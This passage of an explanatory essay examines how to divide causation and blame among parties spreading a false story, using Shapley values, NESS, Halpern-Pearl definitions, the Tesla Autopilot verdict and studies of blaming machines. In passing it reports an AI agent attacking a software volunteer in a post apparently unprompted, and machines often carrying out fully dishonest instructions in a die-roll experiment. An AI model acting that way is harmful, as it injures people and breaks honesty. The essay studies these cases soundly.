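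A model that fits the data well may reveal little about causes. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) found that a Hawkes process described users' repeated sharing of a conspiracy theory much better than models in which earlier shares have no effect on later ones. This shows that the shares come in bursts, but each share might prompt the next, or the user might read and post a lot in one evening.

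Fitting a model to data is even easier when researchers can choose among many runs. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) simulated how accounts gained followers and kept the 10% of runs that best matched the real figures. When it kept the best 20%, the simulated figures diverged from the real ones towards the end of 2020, possibly because Twitter was removing COVID-19 misinformation. A model fitted only to past retweets could not have predicted those removals.

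Removing bots would be a change of the same kind. Their operator might register new ones, and the recommender system would fill the gaps in people's feeds, perhaps with the same story from another account. A model fitted to data from when the bots were active has no information about either response. The closest thing to a real test is the study of false cancer claims on Twitter, which could not detect a fall in people's sharing after most of the likely bots had gone. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, removing a bot also removes people's retweets of it.

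Researchers can check some parts of a model without knowing how events would otherwise have gone. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) tests whether a language model can predict how a particular user replied to a particular post, which is a stricter test than whether the replies look plausible. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes a simulation of crisis discussions on Telegram, calibrated to real data, in which researchers know which accounts belong to an influence operation because they put them there. They use it to test detection methods, but a similar simulation could test methods for estimating causal effects. Researchers could give simulated bots a known effect, then see whether a method recovers that effect from the resulting posts. A method that failed would not deserve trust on real data, but one that passed might still fail if real people behave differently from the simulated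 ones.

Randomised experiments would be a better check where they exist. Researchers could fit a model to the control group's behaviour, use it to predict what the treated group did, and compare the prediction with the result.

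## Can responsibility be divided into percentages?

In this version of the example, bots and a celebrity spread the false story about the bank. Suppose the social network could replay that night repeatedly, leaving out a different party each time, and count the story's views. It would then know how many views the story would have had without each party, which experiments and simulations can only estimate.

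| Who spreads the story | Views |
|---|---|
| Bots alone | 10,000 |
| Celebrity alone | 40,000 |
| Both | 100,000 |

Even with these figures, people could reasonably disagree about what percentage of the views the bots caused. Removing the bots loses 60,000 views and removing the celebrity loses 90,000, so by the but-for test the bots account for 60% of the views and the celebrity for 90%, a total of 150%.

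The total is more than 100% because 50,000 of the views depend on both the bots and the celebrity. Perhaps her post sends people to search for the story, and the bots' posts fill the search results. Each but-for figure includes all 50,000, so adding the figures counts those views twice. Each figure is still correct on its own, and a network that can block the bots but not the celebrity needs to know that blocking them would prevent 60,000 views. But 60% and 90% can't be used as shares of a bill.

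### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always gives shares that add up to the whole. The parties join one at a time, and each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining.

| Order | Bots add | Celebrity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bots, then celebrity | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Celebrity, then bots | 60,000 | 40,000 |
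| Average | 35,000 | 65,000 |

If v stands for the views that a group of parties would bring, the bots' share is

½ × [v(bots) + v(both) − v(celebrity)] = ½ × [10,000 + 100,000 − 40,000] = 35,000.

We get the same result by giving each party the views it would have brought alone plus half of the 50,000 joint views. The argument for halving them is that removing either party would lose all 50,000, so neither contributed more to them than the other. But other rules also produce shares that add up to 100%.

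| Rule for the 50,000 joint views | Bots | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| All to the bots | 60% | 40% |
| Half each (Shapley value) | 35% | 65% |
| In proportion to what each would bring alone | 20% | 80% |
| All to the celebrity | 10% | 90% |

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. In the example, the bots' operator could object to paying for more than the 60,000 views that depended on the bots, and the celebrity could object to paying for more than 90,000. Any judgment that gives the bots between 10% and 60% is therefore acceptable. Dehez and Ferey show that acceptable judgments correspond to Shapley values with unequal weights, so we can infer the weights from a judgment. A judge who put 20% on the bots would, in effect, have given them a fifth of the joint views.

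Only one of the two orders happened. If the bots posted at midnight and the celebrity at eight, counting only the first row of the calculation would give her 90% merely because she posted last. The order matters in a different way if she found the story through the bots, because she would have brought no views without them. The bots' share would then rise from 35% to 55%.

### Adding the recommender system

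The network's recommender system was running all night, so the figures already include its effect. Suppose that with a newest-first feed instead, the bots alone would have brought 2,000 views, the celebrity alone 24,000 and both together 40,000. The recommender system alone would have brought none, because without the other two it has no story to recommend. The three can now be added in six possible orders.

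| Order (thousands of views) | Bots add | Celebrity adds | Recommender adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots, celebrity, recommender | 2 | 38 | 60 |
| Bots, recommender, celebrity | 2 | 90 | 8 |
| Celebrity, bots, recommender | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| Celebrity, recommender, bots | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Recommender, bots, celebrity | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Recommender, celebrity, bots | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 51 | 24 |

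Adding the recommender system to the calculation lowers the bots' share from 35% to 25% and the celebrity's from 65% to 51%, although the events are the same. The two-party calculation had divided the recommender system's contribution between the bots and the celebrity.

A new party changes the shares only if it affects the outcome. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses three people who lean on a parked car at the top of a mountain and send it over the edge, though any two would have been enough. The paper then adds a fourth person, who was speeding on a distant highway at the time. His share is zero, and the others' shares stay the same. The company that hosts the website with the bank story is harder to leave out, because the story might not have spread without the company.

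Shares can also change when one party becomes two. If a harm needs both the bots and the celebrity, each gets half the responsibility. If two operators each run half of the bots, and the harm needs all of them, the three parties get a third each. The bots' combined share rises from a half to two-thirds because their ownership was split.

The calculation needs three figures for two parties, seven for three and 1,023 for ten. Only the figure for all the parties together describes something that happened. The rest are estimates, and errors in them change the shares. If the celebrity alone would have brought 70,000 views instead of 40,000, the bots' share in the two-party calculation is 20%, not 35%.

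Someone must also decide what "without the recommender system" means. According to Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, a basic requirement of legal responsibility is that the wrongful aspect of someone's conduct caused the injury. On that view, a court should compare the recommender system with a more careful one, perhaps one that held back unverified claims about banks, rather than with a newest-first feed, because running a recommender system is not wrong in itself. The network's share would then depend on how careful a system the court chose for the comparison.

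### When the harm either happens or doesn't

The story's views can be divided between the bots and the celebrity, but queues outside a bank either form or don't. Suppose they form once the story reaches a threshold number of views. If the threshold is 5,000, either party alone is enough. If it is 30,000, the celebrity alone is enough but the bots alone are not. If it is 50,000, the queues form only if both spread the story.

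Under the but-for test, the celebrity is the cause at 30,000 and both parties are causes at 50,000. At 5,000 neither is a cause, which is the problem of overdetermination.

The looser test, which counts both cooks as causes of the ruined soup, is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. At 5,000 views, the bots and the celebrity are both causes, for the same reason as the cooks. At 30,000, every sufficient set contains the celebrity and would still be sufficient without the bots, so only she is a cause. At 50,000, both are causes again.

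NESS also counts all three people who leaned on the car as causes of its destruction, though none of them was necessary or sufficient. Some lawyers think that goes too far, and *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) warns about this kind of result.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects instead that NESS doesn't define "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking still seem to be a sufficient set for her death, which would make Claire a cause as well. Wright answers that the poison causes the death only if Pamela is still alive when it takes effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because she dies whether or not it holds.

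#### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, avoid the word "sufficient". They describe a situation with variables and with equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version. Some fact or combination of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

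1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if X had been different while some chosen set of other variables, which may be empty, kept the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Let B, C and Q be 1 if the bots post, the celebrity posts and queues form, and 0 otherwise. At 5,000 views, Q is 1 if B or C is 1. Changing only B to 0 does not prevent the queues, because C keeps its actual value of 1. Changing both does, so the pair is the cause and each party is only part of it. The earlier versions of the definition let us suppose that the celebrity had not posted, so they counted each party as a cause in its own right. At 50,000 views, every version makes each party a cause.

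The definition also handles a potential cause that arrives too late. Suppose the celebrity's post fills the streets with queues at eight, and a rival bot network that could have done the same starts posting at nine. We add a variable for whether anybody queued because of the nine o'clock posts. Nobody did, so we hold it at 0. There would then be no queues without the celebrity, so she is a cause. Removing the rival network changes nothing, so it is not a cause.

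Without the extra variable, the model could not distinguish the celebrity from the rival network. The person who builds the model chooses which variables to include, much as the person who calculates a Shapley value chooses which parties to list. Halpern sees this choice as an advantage because it gets people arguing about which model best describes the events. He also knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of cause is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest.

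#### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no question into a number. They count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular party. If that count is N, the party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1).

If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

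The table compares the tests on the bank queues.

| Views needed for queues | But-for causes | NESS causes | Causes under Halpern's 2015 definition | Degree of responsibility (bots, celebrity) | Shapley value (bots, celebrity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Neither | Both | The pair together | ½, ½ | 50%, 50% |
| 30,000 | Celebrity | Celebrity | Celebrity | 0, 1 | 0%, 100% |
| 50,000 | Both | Both | Each | 1, 1 | 50%, 50% |

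The Shapley value is the same whether either party could have caused the queues alone or neither could. The degree of responsibility differs between these cases, but it isn't a share. The two parties' degrees add up to 1 at 5,000 views and 2 at 50,000. In the invented market crash, fifty AI agents each sold 1,000 contracts, and it took more than 30,000 to cause a collapse. One firm's sales would have been decisive only if 19 other firms had held back, so each firm's degree is 1/20 and the fifty degrees add up to 2.5.

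The measure also takes little account of how much each person contributes. In an example from Ferey and Dehez, three people put weights on a railway bridge that will collapse under the next train if the extra load reaches six units. One adds six units and the others add three each. Each person's degree of responsibility is ½, since each would be decisive if one particular other weight were missing. The Shapley value is two-thirds for the person who added six units and a sixth for each of the others, which seems closer to what most people would say. Halpern calls the simple formula "naive" and suggests giving variables different weights, though someone would then have to choose the weights.

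Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew. Suppose the celebrity thinks there is an 80% chance that her post will do no harm, a 10% chance that it will be decisive, and a 10% chance that queues will form when either she or the bots would have been enough to cause them. Her degree of blame is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.15. A court may prefer the probabilities that a sensible person would have assigned in her place, and that person might have thought harm much more likely.

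### Thirty-three percent of a car crash

Juries assign percentages of fault without any of these formulas. Under comparative fault, a jury divides the fault for an injury among the people and companies responsible, and a defendant's share reduces or limits what that defendant has to pay.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer the car and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

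In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The total award was $329 million, as CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | about $129 million |
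| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | about $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, all from Tesla | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | about $242.6 million |

Tesla owes 74% of the total award, although the jury assigned it 33% of the responsibility. Punitive damages punish a defendant, so the judgment did not reduce them for McGee's share. Tesla was the only defendant, and the judgment did not order McGee to pay the other 67% of the compensation.

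#### What the jury was deciding

The plaintiffs had to prove that the car or its warnings were defective and that the defect caused the crash, which are both yes-or-no questions. The jury had to compare Tesla's fault with McGee's only after answering yes to both. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) likewise treats causation, legal responsibility and final liability as separate issues.

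The plaintiffs said the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The judge let the jury decide, concluding that more restrictive alternatives might have reduced foreseeable misuse, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants.

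McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. If the plaintiffs were right that a better design would also have prevented the crash, his inattention and the design were both but-for causes. Chockler and Halpern's formula then gives each a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value gives each half. The jury's 67% and 33% can't have come from either calculation. They look like rounded thirds, and probably reflect a feeling that McGee had behaved about twice as badly as Tesla.

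The jury divided fault between a distracted driver and a company it thought had sold a defective car. Its verdict does not mean that Autopilot caused a third of the crash, or that removing Autopilot would prevent a third of similar crashes. Another jury could have chosen 25% or 40%, and each percentage point was worth about $1.3 million in compensation.

#### The appeal

*Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. In its motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. If accepted, this argument would reduce Tesla's 33% share of responsibility to zero.

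Tesla also asked the court to cut the compensation to no more than $69 million, of which it would owe about $23 million. It argued that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation a defendant owes after the reduction for other people's fault, which would be about $128 million on the jury's figures. If an appeal court agreed with that limit, the 33% would affect the punitive damages too, and each percentage point would be worth about four times as much.

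In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July several business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argued that makers would stop adding safety features if juries could punish them for not adding more. Florida's attorney general also filed a brief, and Electrek notes that its arguments overlap with those for a state bill to limit manufacturers' liability. The bill died in committee in March. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

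### For and against percentages

The main argument for percentages is that someone has to bear the loss. If a court refuses to divide a $129 million loss between two parties, one of them or the victims will bear all of it. Some rules divide losses without measuring each party's responsibility. Britain's reimbursement rule makes two payment firms each bear half the loss from a fraud, and the Principles of European Tort Law, a proposed common code, presume equal shares in some cases where nobody can tell how much each party caused.

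Percentages also allow partial causes to count. In another of Ferey and Dehez's examples, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, and the fish die if the total reaches 75 units. One firm pours in 50 units and the others 30 each. Only the first firm passes the but-for test, because the fish would have survived without its chemicals but would have died if either of the other firms had poured in nothing. Making the first firm pay everything would excuse the other two, even though the fish would have survived if neither had polluted. The Shapley value gives those two a sixth each.

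Counting partial causes can also encourage people to take care. If two parties each know that the other's carelessness will excuse their own, neither has much reason to be careful. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) finds that both NESS and the Shapley value give people the right incentives when they act at the same time, and favors the Shapley value.

Some lawyers have long doubted that anyone can divide causes. Ferey and Dehez quote the French jurist Boris Starck, who wrote in 1970 that there was no conceivable criterion for weighing the causal influence of several factors. His remark fits the 50,000 joint views. No further evidence could show which of them belong to the bots, because none would exist without both parties. The claim that the bots caused 35% of the views therefore rests partly on a decision to split the joint views equally. Removing the bots would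 prevent 60% of the views, so the 35% figure also misleads anyone who wants to know what removing them would achieve.

Value judgements can also enter formal definitions of cause. Halpern describes a later addition to his and Pearl's definition that ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores those less normal than what happened. Normality depends on how often something happens and on moral rules and conventions. He acknowledges that someone building a model could dismiss almost any cause by choosing a convenient ranking.

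These objections are strongest against a single percentage that combines causation and fault. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, offers a partial remedy. It first divides the damage by causation as far as possible, then divides the rest by comparing the parties' responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* argues that a model based on the Shapley value fits this two-step method.

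In the bank example, the bots' operator would first be responsible for 10,000 views and the celebrity for 40,000. A jury would then divide only the 50,000 joint views. If it gave the operator 80% of those because he knew the story was false and she didn't, each would be responsible for 50,000 views in all. Another jury might disagree about the 80%, but the figure would clearly be a judgement about fault.

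Researchers who are not dividing a bill have less need for a single percentage. They can report that the bots alone would have brought 10,000 views, the celebrity alone 40,000, and both together 100,000. Readers can then split the 50,000 views that depended on both however they like, or leave them undivided.

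## Why does blame settle on the wrong party?

People usually assign blame long before anyone has estimated what each party contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that large organisations make it hard to find the people responsible. Andreas Matthias, a computer specialist, thought that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how blame falls on whoever was working closest to the machine. Psychologists have since tested how volunteers assign blame, with mixed results.

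### Too many people to blame

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017), written with oil spills and bank failures in mind, argues that punishing only individuals may hurt people who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats everyone inside it as equally guilty or equally innocent.

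Thompson's remedy is to stop accepting poor excuses. He holds that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An official may well be right to say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", but if that excuses one official, it excuses all the others, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. To be responsible for a mistake, an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely.

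One objection is that blame is harder to trace when many people contribute to an outcome, but it doesn't shrink, because it is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the invented bank story is fragmented. The marketing company is responsible for publishing text that nobody had read, the operator for what his bots reposted, and the television presenter for showing the story to two million people. Thompson also recommends describing outcomes precisely, because "the environmental harm" may have no identifiable author while "the failure to take the usual precautions" often does.

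He concedes that the harm can still be far greater than the individual faults combined. He therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers in advance to look for flaws in how the organisation works, and to hold them responsible if they do nothing. The overseers would have to know the organisation well and also be independent of it, which is difficult because people learn most from friends on the inside. Online sharing is also harder to oversee because the website, the bots' operator and the presenter don't belong to any common organisation, so only the social network or a regulator could appoint an overseer.

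### When nobody could have predicted it

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how we normally assign responsibility for machines. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. In each case we blame the person who had control. Matthias argues that this doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.

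Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn an office tower's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The maker may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually perform very well on average, but could not have predicted that wait. The building's operator gave no command that caused it. Matthias thinks blaming either of them would be unjust. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

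The obvious reply is that somebody chose to install the lifts, and they didn't have to predict a particular wait to know that a system which learns by trial and error will make errors. Matthias half accepts this in a footnote, saying the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose, and that statistics about a machine's reliability don't help to assign responsibility for a single error. The point about statistics is weak, because Thompson's standard for executives requires only that they should have known what kinds of mistake were likely, and statistics can show that.

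Choosing to use a machine can also be reasonable. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and then runs into a child. As with the Law Commission's household robot, nobody may be at fault if everyone took proper care. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

A gap in responsibility is more troubling when the harm looks like a deliberate wrong. Suppose the AI agent that attacked the software volunteer Scott Shambaugh in a post did so without being told to. Its operator was careless at most, yet the post reads as if someone meant to hurt Shambaugh. We can blame the operator for any carelessness in deploying the agent, but that is a different and usually smaller wrong than malice, and it leaves nobody to blame for the malice.

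Few of the harms in earlier sections involve a gap of this kind. Waddell & Reed's selling program followed one simple rule, and Navinder Sarao's program did what he paid programmers to make it do. Describing such software as autonomous implies a gap that doesn't exist and lets its owners avoid blame.

### The nearest operator

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can do the same for machines. When a complex system fails, an operator who had little control over it can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

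One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. They thought there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily" on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that such coverage left out the design of the control room and the managers, who had known for weeks about the blockages that started the trouble.

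Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. French investigators listed problems with training and the aircraft's feedback as well as the crew's mistakes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

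Elish chose her cases because they show the pattern, so we can't infer from them how common it is. In one counterexample she gives, the press blamed the computer after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She suggests that crumple zones form in the first days after a well-publicised accident, whereas investigators had spent months on the Therac-25 before the story became public. Regulators also investigated Knight Capital and Citigroup at length, and they mainly blamed the firms, not the technician or the trader.

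On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Air France and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter and "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash of Flight 447, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court cleared both in 2023. Airbus (2026) said it would appeal, and pointed out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019. The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the investigators' report, which counted the crew's responses among the causes. In correcting the acquittal, the court may have come close to the opposite error of overlooking the crew's part.

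An operator can take blame that belongs to others and still be partly at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car, were switched off in self-driving mode. Within about a week the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Police later said the driver had been streaming a television show. If so, she deserves some blame, but her mistake doesn't excuse the people who built a system that relied on a bored person to react in seconds.

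### Does a sharer's choice break the chain?

Someone who shares a false story differs from a pilot or a safety driver because she chose to pass it on. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of when such a choice frees the person who started the chain from responsibility. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* summarises their account. A fire needs a dropped match, oxygen and something to burn, but we call only the match the cause because the other two are normal background conditions. A later person's act breaks the chain only if it is equally abnormal, which requires it to be "free, voluntary and informed".

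Suppose a man fakes a photograph of rats in a restaurant kitchen and posts it online. Three people share it, and 100,000 people see it through their posts.

| Sharer | What she knew | Views | Does her choice break the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular customer, who looked closely and was fooled | Nothing that suggested a fake | 50,000 | No |
| A comedian, who shared it because it was funny | That it might be fake | 30,000 | Probably not |
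| A rival restaurant's owner | That it was fake | 20,000 | Yes, if she acted independently |

The customer acted freely but was not informed, so the responsibility falls on the faker rather than on her. A real example is Alfie Malone, who compared the Pikesville recording with the principal's own voice before resharing it.

The comedian is a harder case. She was not fully informed, and the faker was counting on people like her, so her choice does not relieve him of blame. But the more strongly she suspected a fake, the closer she came to making an informed choice. It seems best to blame the faker for all the harm that came through her post, and to blame her too for spreading something she had reason to doubt.

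The rival knew what she was doing, so on Hart and Honoré's view she is responsible for the harm from her 20,000 views, and the faker answers only for the other 80,000. The doctrine applies only to people who act independently of the first wrongdoer, because the result would be hard to accept if he had sent her the picture hoping she would use it. Even if they had never met, she could not have posted the picture without him, so he is still a but-for cause of all 100,000 views, though her choice limits his responsibility.

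The theory also depends on what counts as normal. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) examines Hart and Honoré's claim that courts take their distinction between causes and mere conditions from everyday judgement. But everyday judgement varies from person to person. To an engineer at a social network, careless resharing is a mere condition because it happens all day, and the fake is the cause. A teacher who warns pupils about fakes every week might see the fake as the condition and the resharing as the cause. If courts rely on ordinary ideas of cause, any consistent bias in those ideas could affect their verdicts.

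### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues looked for such a bias in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* by asking people about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

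In each of five studies, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the human driver more than the machine when both failed to avoid a pedestrian. On a scale from 0 to 100, a machine acting as main driver scored 57.2 for blame if the second driver was a person, but 68 if the second driver was another machine, even though the main driver did exactly the same thing in both cases.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
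|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues stress that the result held every time, and they worry that juries will be too lenient with car makers. But the effect was smallest in the study that best represents the American public, and a gap of 2.6 points is weak support for a prediction about juries. The Miami jury in the Tesla case also blamed the driver more, but it was not lenient with the company.

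People may blame a driver even when they know the driver had little control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame on the driver although they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid. Their awareness of this makes the study more direct support for Elish.

#### Anger at an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a company that hired almost no women because female applicants received low ratings. Some read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and others that an algorithm did. In the main test, with 770 people, outrage averaged 73.4 out of 100 toward the specialist and 61.1 toward the algorithm. Participants also saw the algorithm as less prejudiced, which seems to explain the difference.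 In a later study, people were less likely to hold the company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

The researchers first tested 240 people and found no significant difference in outrage, so they recruited more. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely, though they registered the decision publicly and then found the same effect in five further studies. The difference was small in the largest of those, which tested 1,503 people in Britain. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the human would be angrier about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

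Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported the reverse in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Rivalry between laboratories can't explain the disagreement, because Bigman worked on both projects. The short published summary of the later work doesn't explain it either.

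#### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegating to software can also change how people behave. In the main task of *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025), participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About three-quarters were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to report the rolls, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could set the machine a goal between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

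A person can ask a machine for more profit without thinking about how it will get it, but writing a rule for lying makes her face what she is doing. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also reports that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

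The sums were small and nobody in particular lost money, so the rates may not carry over to fraud or market manipulation. But the experiment weakens a common defence, in which an operator gives an AI agent a broad goal, doesn't look again, and later says he never told it to lie. By Thompson's standard, his ignorance excuses him only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and the participants who asked for maximum profit could easily guess how the machine would get it.

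#### The studies of 2026

Three papers from 2026 reach different conclusions. One of them, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, describes an experiment in which 50 people read about a harm involving an AI system and its user. They judged that the AI contributed more to the harm than the user did, deserved more blame and was better able to foresee the outcome, with average foresight ratings of 67.9 for the AI and 38.1 for the user. When the story also included the system's developer, the user's blame fell but the AI's did not.

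*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) kept the person the same and varied whether their teammate was an AI or another human. Participants held the person more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the teammate was an AI. The researchers suspected that people see an AI as having less autonomy, and so see the human as the one who made the decision.

The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. People can blame an AI more than its user and still blame the user more than they would if she had worked with a human colleague. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, also notes that the direction of the difference depends on the comparison. It uses the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves to other parties when jurors cannot assign any to the AI. Real courts face the same situation,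 since an AI system cannot be a defendant. Who gets the blame can therefore depend on which parties are available to blame, just as adding the recommender system changed everybody's Shapley value.

### Who gains from getting it wrong

Many attribution errors are honest, but some also benefit the people who repeat them. Social networks can gain by blaming bots, because they can delete fake accounts without changing the recommender system that earns their money. X had a further interest in the data-centre case because of its owner's other companies. Networks can also gain by blaming users. After the Southport murders, courts jailed people for their posts, while the platforms were not penalised.

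Firms that sell automation benefit if the machine gets the credit and the operator gets the blame. Elish quotes a 1986 newspaper article that promised an Airbus smart enough to protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". She also explains that American certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. Tesla's claim that the driver was the sole cause of the Florida crash would also clear the automation of blame.

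A company that makes decisions with software may prefer to blame the software. If Bigman and colleagues are right, an employer whose algorithm discriminates will face less anger, and perhaps less liability, than one whose manager does. However, they also found that companies get less praise when an algorithm reduces inequality than when employees do.

Governments may find it convenient to blame an individual, a foreign state or nobody. Prosecutors could charge Navinder Sarao over his orders on the day of the flash crash, but they could not charge the market for being fragile. Blaming a protest on foreign bots is attractive to a minister because it avoids having to change the policy. Thompson says the 9/11 Commission declined to blame any official. One of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart.

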